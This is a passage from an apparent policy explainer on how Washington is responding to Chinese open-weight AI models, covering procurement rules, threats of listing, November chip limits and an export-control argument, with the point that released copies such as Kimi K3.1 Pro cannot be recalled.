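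Procurement rules have the strongest legal basis, since the government can decide what it buys. They could also influence companies that sell to both the government and the public and don't want to maintain two versions of a product. Officials would need to know which models a product contains to enforce the rules, which can be hard to determine. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, had a hidden Chinese base model.

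By December 2026 Washington had not adopted a general ban on using Chinese open weights. One source described its policy to Axios as "slower and more durable", a mixture of procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. The November chip limits are more concrete, but they affect models that China has not yet trained.

None of these measures can remove Kimi K3.1 Pro from computers around the world. Those aimed at American users could reduce dependence on Chinese developers and the risk of hidden flaws in American software, but they would not stop a criminal abroad or a Chinese army unit from using their own copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can reduce the risks of open models if they apply at the right points. For a Chinese model, those points come before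 publication, when the developer still needs chips and may still need answers from American models.
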